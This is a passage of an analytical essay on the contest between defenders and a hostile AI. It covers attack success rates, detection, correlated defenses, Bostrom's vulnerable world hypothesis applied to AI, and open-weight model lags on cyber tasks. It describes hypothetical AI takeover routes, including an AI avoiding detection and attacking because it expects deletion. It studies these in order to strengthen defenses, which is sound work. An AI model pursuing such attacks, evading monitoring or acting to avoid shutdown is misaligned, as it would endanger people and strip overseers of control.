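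However, copies of one program probably don't act independently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of data from METR, which measures what AI agents can do. When an agent tried the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. An AI that fails at a task will therefore often fail at it again, and so will its copies.

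In the extreme case, the 1 percent average means that the AI's method always works on one target in a hundred and never on the rest. A hundred attempts on a single target then have a combined chance of 1 percent, whereas one attempt on each of a hundred randomly chosen targets still has a 63 percent chance. An attacker can therefore keep most of the advantage of repeated attempts if any hospital or company will do, but not if it needs one particular laboratory or command system. Defenders who catch one copy of the AI may also learn to recognize the methods and servers that similar copies use.

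Defenders cannot detect some attempts. Lohn observes that an attacker can search open-source software for flaws without exchanging any data with a victim's machine. The AI can test a thousand ideas on its own copy of the program and use only the one that works. The failures have a q of zero, and defenders see at most the final attack. Monitoring their own networks would not reveal the search, but they can respond by finding the same flaws first.

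Defenders may also notice an attack without learning who was behind it. They can then fix the vulnerability but cannot remove the attacker, so q stays low even if they detect almost every attack. It is unclear whether AI will make attribution harder. Lohn expects that attacks carried out by AI may contain fewer clues from human operators and may be easier to disguise as someone else's work. Other clues would remain, such as the servers used, the motive and intercepted messages, and AI could help investigators combine them.

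Defenders can sometimes limit the number of attempts. A four-digit code has ten thousand possibilities, so a program with unlimited guesses will find it. If the system locks after three guesses, the chance of finding the code falls to 0.03 percent. This works for a login page or an office that approves large payments, but nobody can limit how often an AI searches for software flaws when it runs the search on its own computers.

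### Attacks with many steps

A single successful attack usually requires several successes in a row. According to Lohn, an intruder may have to reach a machine without triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program, and send data out without triggering the systems that look for unusual activity. If each step works 90 percent of the time, a ten-step attack succeeds 35 percent of the time and a twenty-step attack 12 percent of the time. But if an AI raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, its ten-step attacks succeed 90 percent of the time, so the protection that comes from needing many steps may disappear quickly as AI systems improve.

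The calculation also assumes that one failed step ends the attack. If the AI can retry a step until it works or defenders stop it, the formula for repeated attempts applies to each step. At p = 90% and q = 50%, a step eventually works about 95% of the time, and all ten steps eventually work 58% of the time. If nobody is watching, the AI eventually completes every step. A long chain therefore protects defenders mainly when a failed attempt can lead them to stop the AI.

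The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to ordinary tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, and assumed that every minute carries the same risk of a mistake that ends the attempt. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length. An AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80 percent of twenty-minute tasks.

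Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, which would make long attacks easier than simple multiplication implies. But Zhao shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish such a decline. Even if the risk stays constant within every task, it appears to decline because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts suggests that the risk rises for five leading models in an older METR data set, but it relies on assumptions that the data can't verify. In a newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. It therefore remains unclear whether an AI that has completed the first half of an attack is more or less likely to make a mistake in the second. The data also come from test tasks, in which no defender tries to interrupt the agent.

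Some attacks have very few steps. Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers read other people's private information directly from a server. The server existed to give users access to their own information, so there were few other defenses. An attack on an industrial control system with no internet connection takes many more steps, because the intruder has to find a way in and then act without instructions from outside. Persuasion may take only one conversation if the attacker already knows whom to approach, although the person persuaded may still have to get past colleagues and security rules.

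An attacker using an engineered pathogen has to design it, obtain materials, produce it and spread it, and defenders can interfere at each stage. After release, the attack needs almost no further steps, so defenders have to stop the infection itself.

Attacks with the fewest steps tend to cause the least damage. The Heartbleed bug gave attackers data, but they would have needed many more steps to turn it into control over a country. A permanent loss of human control would also require defeating the survivors' response.

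### Layers that fail together

Defenders can lengthen the chain by adding layers of protection. In the Swiss cheese model from accident research, each layer is a slice with holes, and harm occurs only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same situations, the chance is still 10 percent, and nine of the ten layers add no protection.

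Real layers lie somewhere in between, but even a small common weakness matters. If there is a 1 percent chance that a single event defeats all ten layers, such as an attacker gaining control of the account that manages them, the total risk is at least 1 percent. That is a hundred million times higher than the risk calculated by assuming the layers are independent. Adding more layers with the same weakness would not bring the risk below 1 percent.

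Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI and seven ways they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable differences. Their analysis concerns how developers make an AI safe, but the same problem could affect defenses against an AI already at large. If a hospital, its security company and the national cyber agency all use defender AIs built on one model, a trick that deceives one may deceive all three. Adding a less reliable defense can therefore provide more protection than adding a more reliable one, if the less reliable defense fails for different reasons. Offline backups or phone calls to known colleagues might serve this purpose.

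Weaknesses that several defenses share are more dangerous against an intelligent attacker than in accidents. An accident rarely hits a narrow gap that runs through all of them, but an AI can search for that gap and send every attack through it.

### The single domain theorem

Barten and Martin also use the Swiss cheese model, and their "single domain theorem" describes how it might break down. If the attacker can win in one domain, and that win is enough for takeover, the whole defense fails, however strong the protection is in other domains.

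The argument that an attacker needs only one success is conditional, and it is true almost by definition. If winning in one domain is enough to take over, then an AI that has won there can take over. This is a reason not to average over domains, since good software security would help little if a pathogen alone could be enough for a takeover. But the argument does not show that such a domain exists.

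Barten and Martin's example shows how much depends on this condition. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again unless people obey. They call this a relatively short sequence, but it combines hacking or escape, persuasion and military force, and each part would involve many smaller steps. The threat would then have to work on governments that might rather destroy the computers than obey. They also suggest that making an extremely deadly biological weapon plausibly meets the bar. Such a weapon might kill most people, but it would not give lasting control to an AI that still depended on human workers.

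The table gives their speculative ratings of today's balance in six domains.

| Domain | Barten and Martin's rating today | Some of the uncertainties they name |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors attackers | Speed of creating pathogens compared with detecting them; legality and public acceptance of vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Software | Moderately favors attackers | How many zero-days attackers discover; whether mathematical proofs of correctness can cover large programs; how fast defenders adopt protections |
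| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps favors attackers | Whether truth prevails over AI-generated propaganda |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Whether an AI can overcome strong convictions; whether defender AIs can reliably counter manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Speed of sensors and response; invention of new weapons |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | How much money and activity a takeover requires; collusion between AIs |

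The ratings do not measure whether success in a domain would be enough for a takeover. Biology could strongly favor attackers even if no pathogen could bring one about. A domain that slightly favors defenders could still decide the contest if the effects of a rare attack that succeeded there were permanent.

### The attacker's dilemma

Some security specialists reverse the one-success argument. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that the defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. An intruder that spreads to more machines leaves more signs, so larger incidents are more likely to attract attention. Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, calls this the "attacker's dilemma", because attackers have to avoid mistakes throughout the attack if defenders need to catch them only once.

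The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. If each of a hundred compromised machines has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the intruder, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. This is a serious problem for an AI that wants to build up power slowly in many places. Staying hidden for years might require thousands of small successes, and the AI has to break in again each time defenders find and expel it.

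This argument has gaps similar to those in the one-success argument. Signs of an attack are useful only if someone can see and understand them, and Bejtlich acknowledges that security teams often do not control the machines they need to watch. A hundred machines with the same blind spot may all miss the same intruder. After detecting an attack, defenders must still respond to it. Whether they finish in time depends on how fast the harm becomes irreversible, which differs greatly between a stolen password and a spreading infection.

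### Deterring an AI that expects to be shut down

Fear of the consequences restrains many human attackers even when they think they could succeed. Lohn notes that the victim of a cyberattack may respond with hacking, military force or prosecution, and that even criminals protected by a foreign government probably hold back because of this. But the threat of retaliation did not prevent the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which caused widespread damage in 2017.

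An AI caught attacking can't be imprisoned, but it may lose what it would have gained by cooperating. In a simple model, a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, getting caught is worth 0, and not attacking has an expected value of r. An AI that maximizes expected value attacks only if its chance of success, P, is greater than r. At p = 1% and q = 20%, P is 4.8%, so an AI that expects cooperation to be worth even a tenth as much as a takeover does better not to attack.

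If an AI expects its developers to delete it anyway, r is close to zero, and threatening it with deletion changes nothing. People could try to raise r by, for example, promising to keep the AI running or preserve its weights, but it would have to believe them and care about what they offered. Some misaligned goals may also make compromise impossible.

Defenders can still stop an AI they cannot deter. A higher q lowers the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts, whether or not it can be deterred. An AI that expects to be deleted within weeks also has less time to keep trying. If it manages only ten independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, its overall chance is 9.6 percent even if nobody ever catches it. But a fast AI with many copies could fit thousands of attempts into a few weeks, unless each one requires something slow, such as laboratory work or winning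 a person's trust.

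## The vulnerable world hypothesis with a misaligned AI as the actor

The one-success argument doesn't settle whether a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered technologies that might let almost anyone cause one. He was thinking mostly of human perpetrators, so parts of his argument have to change when the actor is a hostile AI.

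### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

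His main thought experiment, "easy nukes", supposes that a nuclear bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to tell his colleagues why they shouldn't publish. That would have spread the secret, and others would have discovered it independently. A ban on nuclear physics would have led physicists to guess at the reason. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

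The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technology keeps developing, civilization will at some point have capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even those that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
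- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- A large population of people and states has a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many seek money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, more than twice the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. By comparison with the GDP threshold, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a threat would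 justify drastic countermeasures. A hostile AI could therefore devastate civilization in his sense without gaining permanent control of it.

The table shows his four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the technology leads to devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for whoever launches it |
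| Type-2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming |
| Type-0 | The technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

In a Type-1 vulnerability, greater destructive power can make up for a weapon being harder to make, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

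### One AI in place of a population

If nuclear weapons were easy to build, so many people could make them that devastation would be almost certain. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and civilization could not survive if each destroyed a city. The danger shrinks quickly if the technology is hard to use. If only a thousand specialists could master it, the same rate would imply about a one-in-a-thousand chance that any of them would be willing to use it.

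A capable misaligned AI removes this protection because it may have both the skill and the motive. It may be able to make an invention itself, so it does not have to wait until someone publishes the invention or until it is easy enough for amateurs.

A misaligned AI could also search for means of destruction more deliberately than people have. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses the argument that if simple means of total destruction existed, they would already have occurred by chance and we would not be here. He replies that chance has explored only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas an adversary who understands the subject can concentrate on the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there, but anyone who understood the chemistry might set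 the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. Ignorance could therefore be the main safeguard against a disaster, and a capable AI might not share that ignorance.

Replacing a population with one actor also weakens part of Bostrom's argument. He expects that if nukes were easy to make, hundreds of people would destroy one city each, without coordinating. He does not claim that one person could devastate civilization this way, since building hundreds of bombs and taking them to hundreds of cities unnoticed would still be a formidable task. An AI can have many copies, but they tend to fail at the same tasks, and physical work in hundreds of places would expose them. A lone attacker is therefore most dangerous with weapons that spread by themselves, such as a pathogen or a computer worm.

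Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities might come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. There would be many actors, as in the vulnerable world hypothesis, but they would share an aim.

The definition has to change in several places for a misaligned AI. "Technological development" must include research that the AI does in secret, because a halt to human research would not stop it. Only the AI needs to have the dangerous capabilities. Preventive policing has to cover computers as well as people. The third feature, "diverse motivations", changes most, because the AI's motives need not be recognizably human. Nielsen remarks that such terms may have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans. The AI might also expect to gain from destroying civilization, in which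 case it would not belong to the apocalyptic residual, whose members would do so despite serious harm to themselves.

With these changes, the hypothesis is that if AI development continues, some misaligned AI will eventually have the ability and a reason to devastate civilization. Devastation will then be extremely likely unless defenders can stop the AI or limit the damage. This version doesn't require destruction to be easy for ordinary people, but it assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will be misaligned.

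### The AI as the black ball or as the one who draws it

People sometimes call AI itself the black ball. In this scenario, developers invent it, expect it to be useful, and learn too late that it is hostile. This is closest to Type-0, in which the risk is hidden and people would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well. Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, where devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors. A misaligned AI fits that description imperfectly, because the AI intends harm even if no person does. Type-0 also fits poorly if the developers know about the danger. When a company launches a risky system because it fears that a rival will launch a worse one, the cause is a failure to coordinate, which is why Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a.

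Alternatively, the AI itself draws the black ball from the urn, where the ball is something it finds and uses, such as a new pathogen. This case is closest to Type-1, with a single AI in place of the apocalyptic residual.

If the AI is the black ball, people have to prevent the disaster before launch, through testing, caution and agreements between developers. If the AI draws the ball, its hostility is dangerous only to the extent that the world contains something it can use, so defenders can still reduce the danger after it escapes by making particular attacks harder or less damaging. Treating the AI as the one who draws is more useful for a contest that begins with a hostile AI already at large. Treating it as the ball would also settle the outcome by definition, since a black ball destroys civilization by default.

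### Would an AI destroy what keeps it running?

The apocalyptic residual consists of people who do not mind dying with everyone else. An AI with long-term goals presumably would mind, because it could not pursue them after its computers had stopped. The research group AI Impacts used this point against the scenario in which an AI kills everyone on Earth within a second. Such an AI would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The specialized chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary skill is known only to engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy.

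AI Impacts considers several ways around this problem. The AI might learn to do everything itself, but without practice its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. People would notice practice more easily than a lie about its goals, because practice means making chips or maintaining a power grid. The AI might instead persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but they are numerous and live all over the world. It might also not care about its survival. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power and kill everyone, but admits that murder-suicide occurs among humans and remains possible for an AI.

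A reader of the post objected that it overstates the difficulties because it leaves out how an AI might try to solve them. The objection has some merit. An AI could run on a small part of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares. It could also leave some engineers alive and threaten them. This might give it years to learn the remaining skills, but it would still need working power stations and people or machines to repair them.

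Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, also treated independence from people as a requirement. According to the technology news site The Sociable, their 2025 study listed four things an AI would need to pose an extinction threat to humanity: the aim of causing extinction, access to key computer-controlled physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to deceive people and avoid detection. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI would not have to hurry, because once people had lost control, they would probably not regain it.

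The dependence may also be temporary. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as a combination of AI systems, factories, mines, chip plants and robots that can maintain itself and grow without human labor. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers this plausible within five to ten years. The forecast is very uncertain because it covers an entire industrial economy. But if companies build automated mines and factories because they are profitable, a hostile AI will not have to practice in secret, since the tests that AI Impacts expects people to notice would look like ordinary business.

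For now, an AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that one with long-term goals and sound judgment would try to kill everyone. It does not rule out a takeover in which people survive and keep working. It also does not rule out devastation in Bostrom's sense, since the surviving 85 percent of humanity might be enough to keep the power stations running. But causing that much damage would be a large risk for the AI, because a chip industry with so many suppliers might not survive even if most of its workers did.

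The restraint is also weaker for an AI that expects its developers to delete it soon, because chips that last five years are more than enough for its immediate purposes.

An AI's dependence on human workers and electricity restrains some attacks more than others. An indiscriminate pathogen or an attack on the whole power grid could also shut down the AI. Exploiting software flaws to steal money or gain secret access doesn't carry that risk. Persuasion is the least restrained, because people who believe the AI keep working and may even protect it.

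### Four remedies against an opponent made of software

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, and establish extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold limited promise and that a general solution needs both policing and governance. The value of each of the four changes when the actor is a hostile AI.

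Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and extremely costly. He favors holding back particularly dangerous research while speeding up protective research, an approach he calls differential technological development. Developers could apply this to AI itself by delaying the riskiest systems before a hostile AI exists. Once a hostile AI exists, a research ban would restrict human scientists but not the AI, and a broad ban would also slow down the defenders. People could still deny the AI physical tools, such as machines that make DNA, because it cannot download them.

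Changing motives looks largely ineffective against the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom estimates that halving its size would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it takes to cause devastation. Halving is a reduction of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it would make a difference in about 5 percent of cases if the uncertainty spans six orders of magnitude, and in about 10 percent if it spans three.

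For AI, by contrast, changing motives is the aim of alignment research. A developer can retrain a model and replace every copy under its control, which nobody can do with violent people. This advantage disappears once copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control. A single alignment failure could also be enough to cause a catastrophe, as could a single determined person with one of the worst pathogens.

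Bostrom's most extreme illustration of preventive policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify what each wearer is doing, and officers review suspicious footage and can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP in total. The authorities would not have to break encryption, because the cameras would show what people type and what appears on their screens.

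That last advantage does not apply to an AI, which needs neither a keyboard nor a screen. The tags might catch people who build or carry something for it, but not a copy searching for software flaws on a rented server. Monitoring computers would be more useful, though a search for software flaws may look much like legitimate security work. Bostrom asks whether officials using any such system could distinguish dangerous actions from those they do not want to prohibit, and in this case they may often be unable to.

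The Panopticon would also be an extremely attractive target. It would run on software, and an AI that seized it could watch nearly everyone and send police against its opponents. This danger exists even if the system works perfectly against human criminals.

Global governance could deny the attacker a refuge by requiring every country to secure its data centers and laboratories and to help shut down the attacker's copies, though no treaty would bind the attacker itself. Bostrom makes a similar point about pathogens, arguing that it would be unacceptable for even one country to lack safeguards. But he also notes that states may take decades to agree, while a new vulnerability might leave only hours or days to respond. An AI that kept its discovery secret would give no warning. A world authority would also be a single point of failure if the attacker could deceive or control the people running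 it.

### How likely is a vulnerable world?

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that his paper barely discusses the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, and does not settle whether either would be desirable overall.

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft in a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or similar means were making small groups steadily more destructive, though many people in the technology industry believed this. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do, partly because heavy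 weapons require large support teams.

This is good evidence against assuming that the world is already drifting towards easy nukes. It is less informative about an AI, which could fill much of a support team with copies of itself. The AI would still need materials and physical labor, so some of the obstacle Sandberg identified would remain.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make a poor guide to policy. One unlikely disaster may be a reason for more government and another a reason for less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. The capture of a Panopticon is a disaster of the second kind, and nobody can say with much confidence that it is less likely than the attack the Panopticon is supposed to prevent.

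Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want a global catastrophe and even fewer have the means to cause one. Terrible attacks already seem feasible, yet they still don't happen. She infers that at least one of three things must be true: catastrophes are harder to cause than they seem, the people who want them are less competent than feared, or existing prevention works better than people think. If the difficulty lies in the physical world, it will also slow down an AI. If past perpetrators were incompetent, their record is weak evidence about what a capable one could do. Prevention that relies on informers and arrests may not work against an AI.

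Brewer begins her discussion of surveillance with the best case, a global system that well-meaning people run effectively and with democratic consent. Even this would discourage free thought and eccentricity, and it might erode trust or make people feel so safe that they neglect other protections. She considers the best case very unlikely. The system could entrench a totalitarian government if the people in charge were not well-meaning, and a system that was not global would miss threats from countries that had not joined. Tabarrok (2022) goes further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, arguing that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk.

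Brewer suggests that if the means of attack are mostly digital, monitoring the internet would burden society less than monitoring everything. To guard against a hostile AI, governments might begin with something narrower still, such as monitoring large data centers, which would affect far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera. But monitoring only data centers would miss an AI that had spread to ordinary machines. Nielsen asks whether designers could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and preserves existing liberties. He presents this as a research goal and has no design for it.

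### How protective technology closes a vulnerability

A vulnerability can be temporary. In Bostrom's account, easy nukes make the world vulnerable from the moment someone discovers them. The vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to produce them. If no protection is possible and technology does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently, which Bostrom thinks may be the case with nuclear weapons.

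Defenders can turn a black ball gray without removing it from the world, because how destructive a technology is depends on its surroundings. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Similarly, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond. The related fragile world hypothesis concerns surroundings that become easier to disrupt as civilization grows more complex.

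The order of inventions matters for this reason. Ideally, a protective technology arrives before the weapon it protects against. If it arrives later, a shorter gap still reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an open vulnerability carries a 2 percent risk of devastation each month. The total risk is 38 percent if the vulnerability stays open for two years and 11 percent if it is closed after six months.

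Protective technology avoids some of the problems of surveillance because defenders do not need to know who the attacker is, read its intentions or watch the whole population. But an AI that fails with one weapon can look for another, so protection against a single weapon may not delay it for long. Defenses that work against a whole class of attacks are more valuable. Bostrom's recommendations include disease monitoring and better air filters, neither of which depends on predicting exactly which pathogen will appear.

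A protective technology closes the vulnerability only after enough people have installed it. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others, possibly including dangerous AI.

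## How much of a head start defenders have

Whether defenders can install protective technology in time depends partly on their head start, which is the time they have with a capability before an attacker can use it. If defenders first get the capability at time t_D and the attacker gets it at time t_A, the head start is:

H = t_A − t_D

H is negative if the attacker gets the capability first.

Who gets a new model first matters because many capabilities help both sides. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser can help the developers fix it or help an intruder exploit it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, both sides search at the same time, whereas a head start lets defenders search alone for a while. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a program, and the developers use it to find and fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. If the attacker gets the model after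 four months, about 410 flaws are left. After seven months, about 210 are left. If the developers fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, the numbers would be about 60 and 8. In this example, the faster repair rate removes more flaws than three extra months would, but some flaws remain in every case, and one may be enough for the attacker.

A published fix can also reveal the flaw. According to an October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the freely downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, the defenders' head start ends when the developers publish the fix, even if no attacker could have found the flaw without it.

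### Adapting before a capability spreads

One way to protect a head start is to keep dangerous models from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues that this cannot work for long, because matching a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to keep everyone from getting a model that can help a novice attack the power grid, it has to control more and more people and machines.

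Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation in practice took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI models have no equivalent bottleneck once they run on ordinary hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the best models within a year.

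Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could prepare by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new models into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Toner offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, partly because restricting AI impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

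Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for months or years, which Toner supports because it delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. Forecasters can also lengthen it by identifying these capabilities sooner, so that defenders start work earlier. AI companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. Toner doubts that the buffer would be long enough if several threats arrived within a few years.

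Toner agrees with others that using the best models to protect everyone against older ones can work in some cases, but treats it as only one part of adaptation. A better model makes a hospital safer only if someone connects it to the hospital's systems, acts on what it finds and keeps the wards running in the meantime.

### Building defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack and that do not depend on a central authority. He calls this program d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential development. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but puts more weight on avoiding concentrated power.

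The program covers physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and what Buterin calls info-defense. He separates the last two by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that someone emptying a stranger's account is a thief, but people may disagree about which political message is misinformation. Buterin thinks people underestimate the progress in computer security. Hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency are available to anyone who can break into the owners' wallets, and most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. That is useful evidence of how well defenses hold against human thieves, though a capable AI might find attacks that they missed.

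Decentralized defenses have a particular advantage against a misaligned AI because they rely less on every defender AI being aligned. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin describes the aim as safety that does not assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". For example, an air filter in every school works even if the national health agency's AI has been corrupted.

The objection from AI safety researchers that Buterin found most compelling was that all this would take decades to build, while human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three. In reply, he considered ways to slow down the danger, such as making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for the resulting harm, which would encourage them to secure it.

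If liability were not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers could, for example, build industrial AI hardware that needs weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so the bodies could not approve one company's machines and refuse another's.

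A soft pause could lengthen the head start if it began before a hostile AI escaped. A pause that began afterwards would be less useful, because it would also switch off most defender AIs and leave consumer machines running. Defenders would gain mainly from work that needs little AI, such as installing filters or replacing old equipment.

### How far behind the public models are

The usual measure of how long a capability takes to spread is the lag between closed and open-weight models. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

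Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's general index of AI capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well.

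| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

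The short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws and breaking weak encryption. The simulated attacks were longer. One required 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how far the models would get against a well-run security team. AISI also considers the longer lag on these attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

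It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months doesn't show further narrowing, although it comes from different tests and a different model. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was still significantly less capable than the newest cyber models.

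The true lag may be longer than the headline figures. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. But private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

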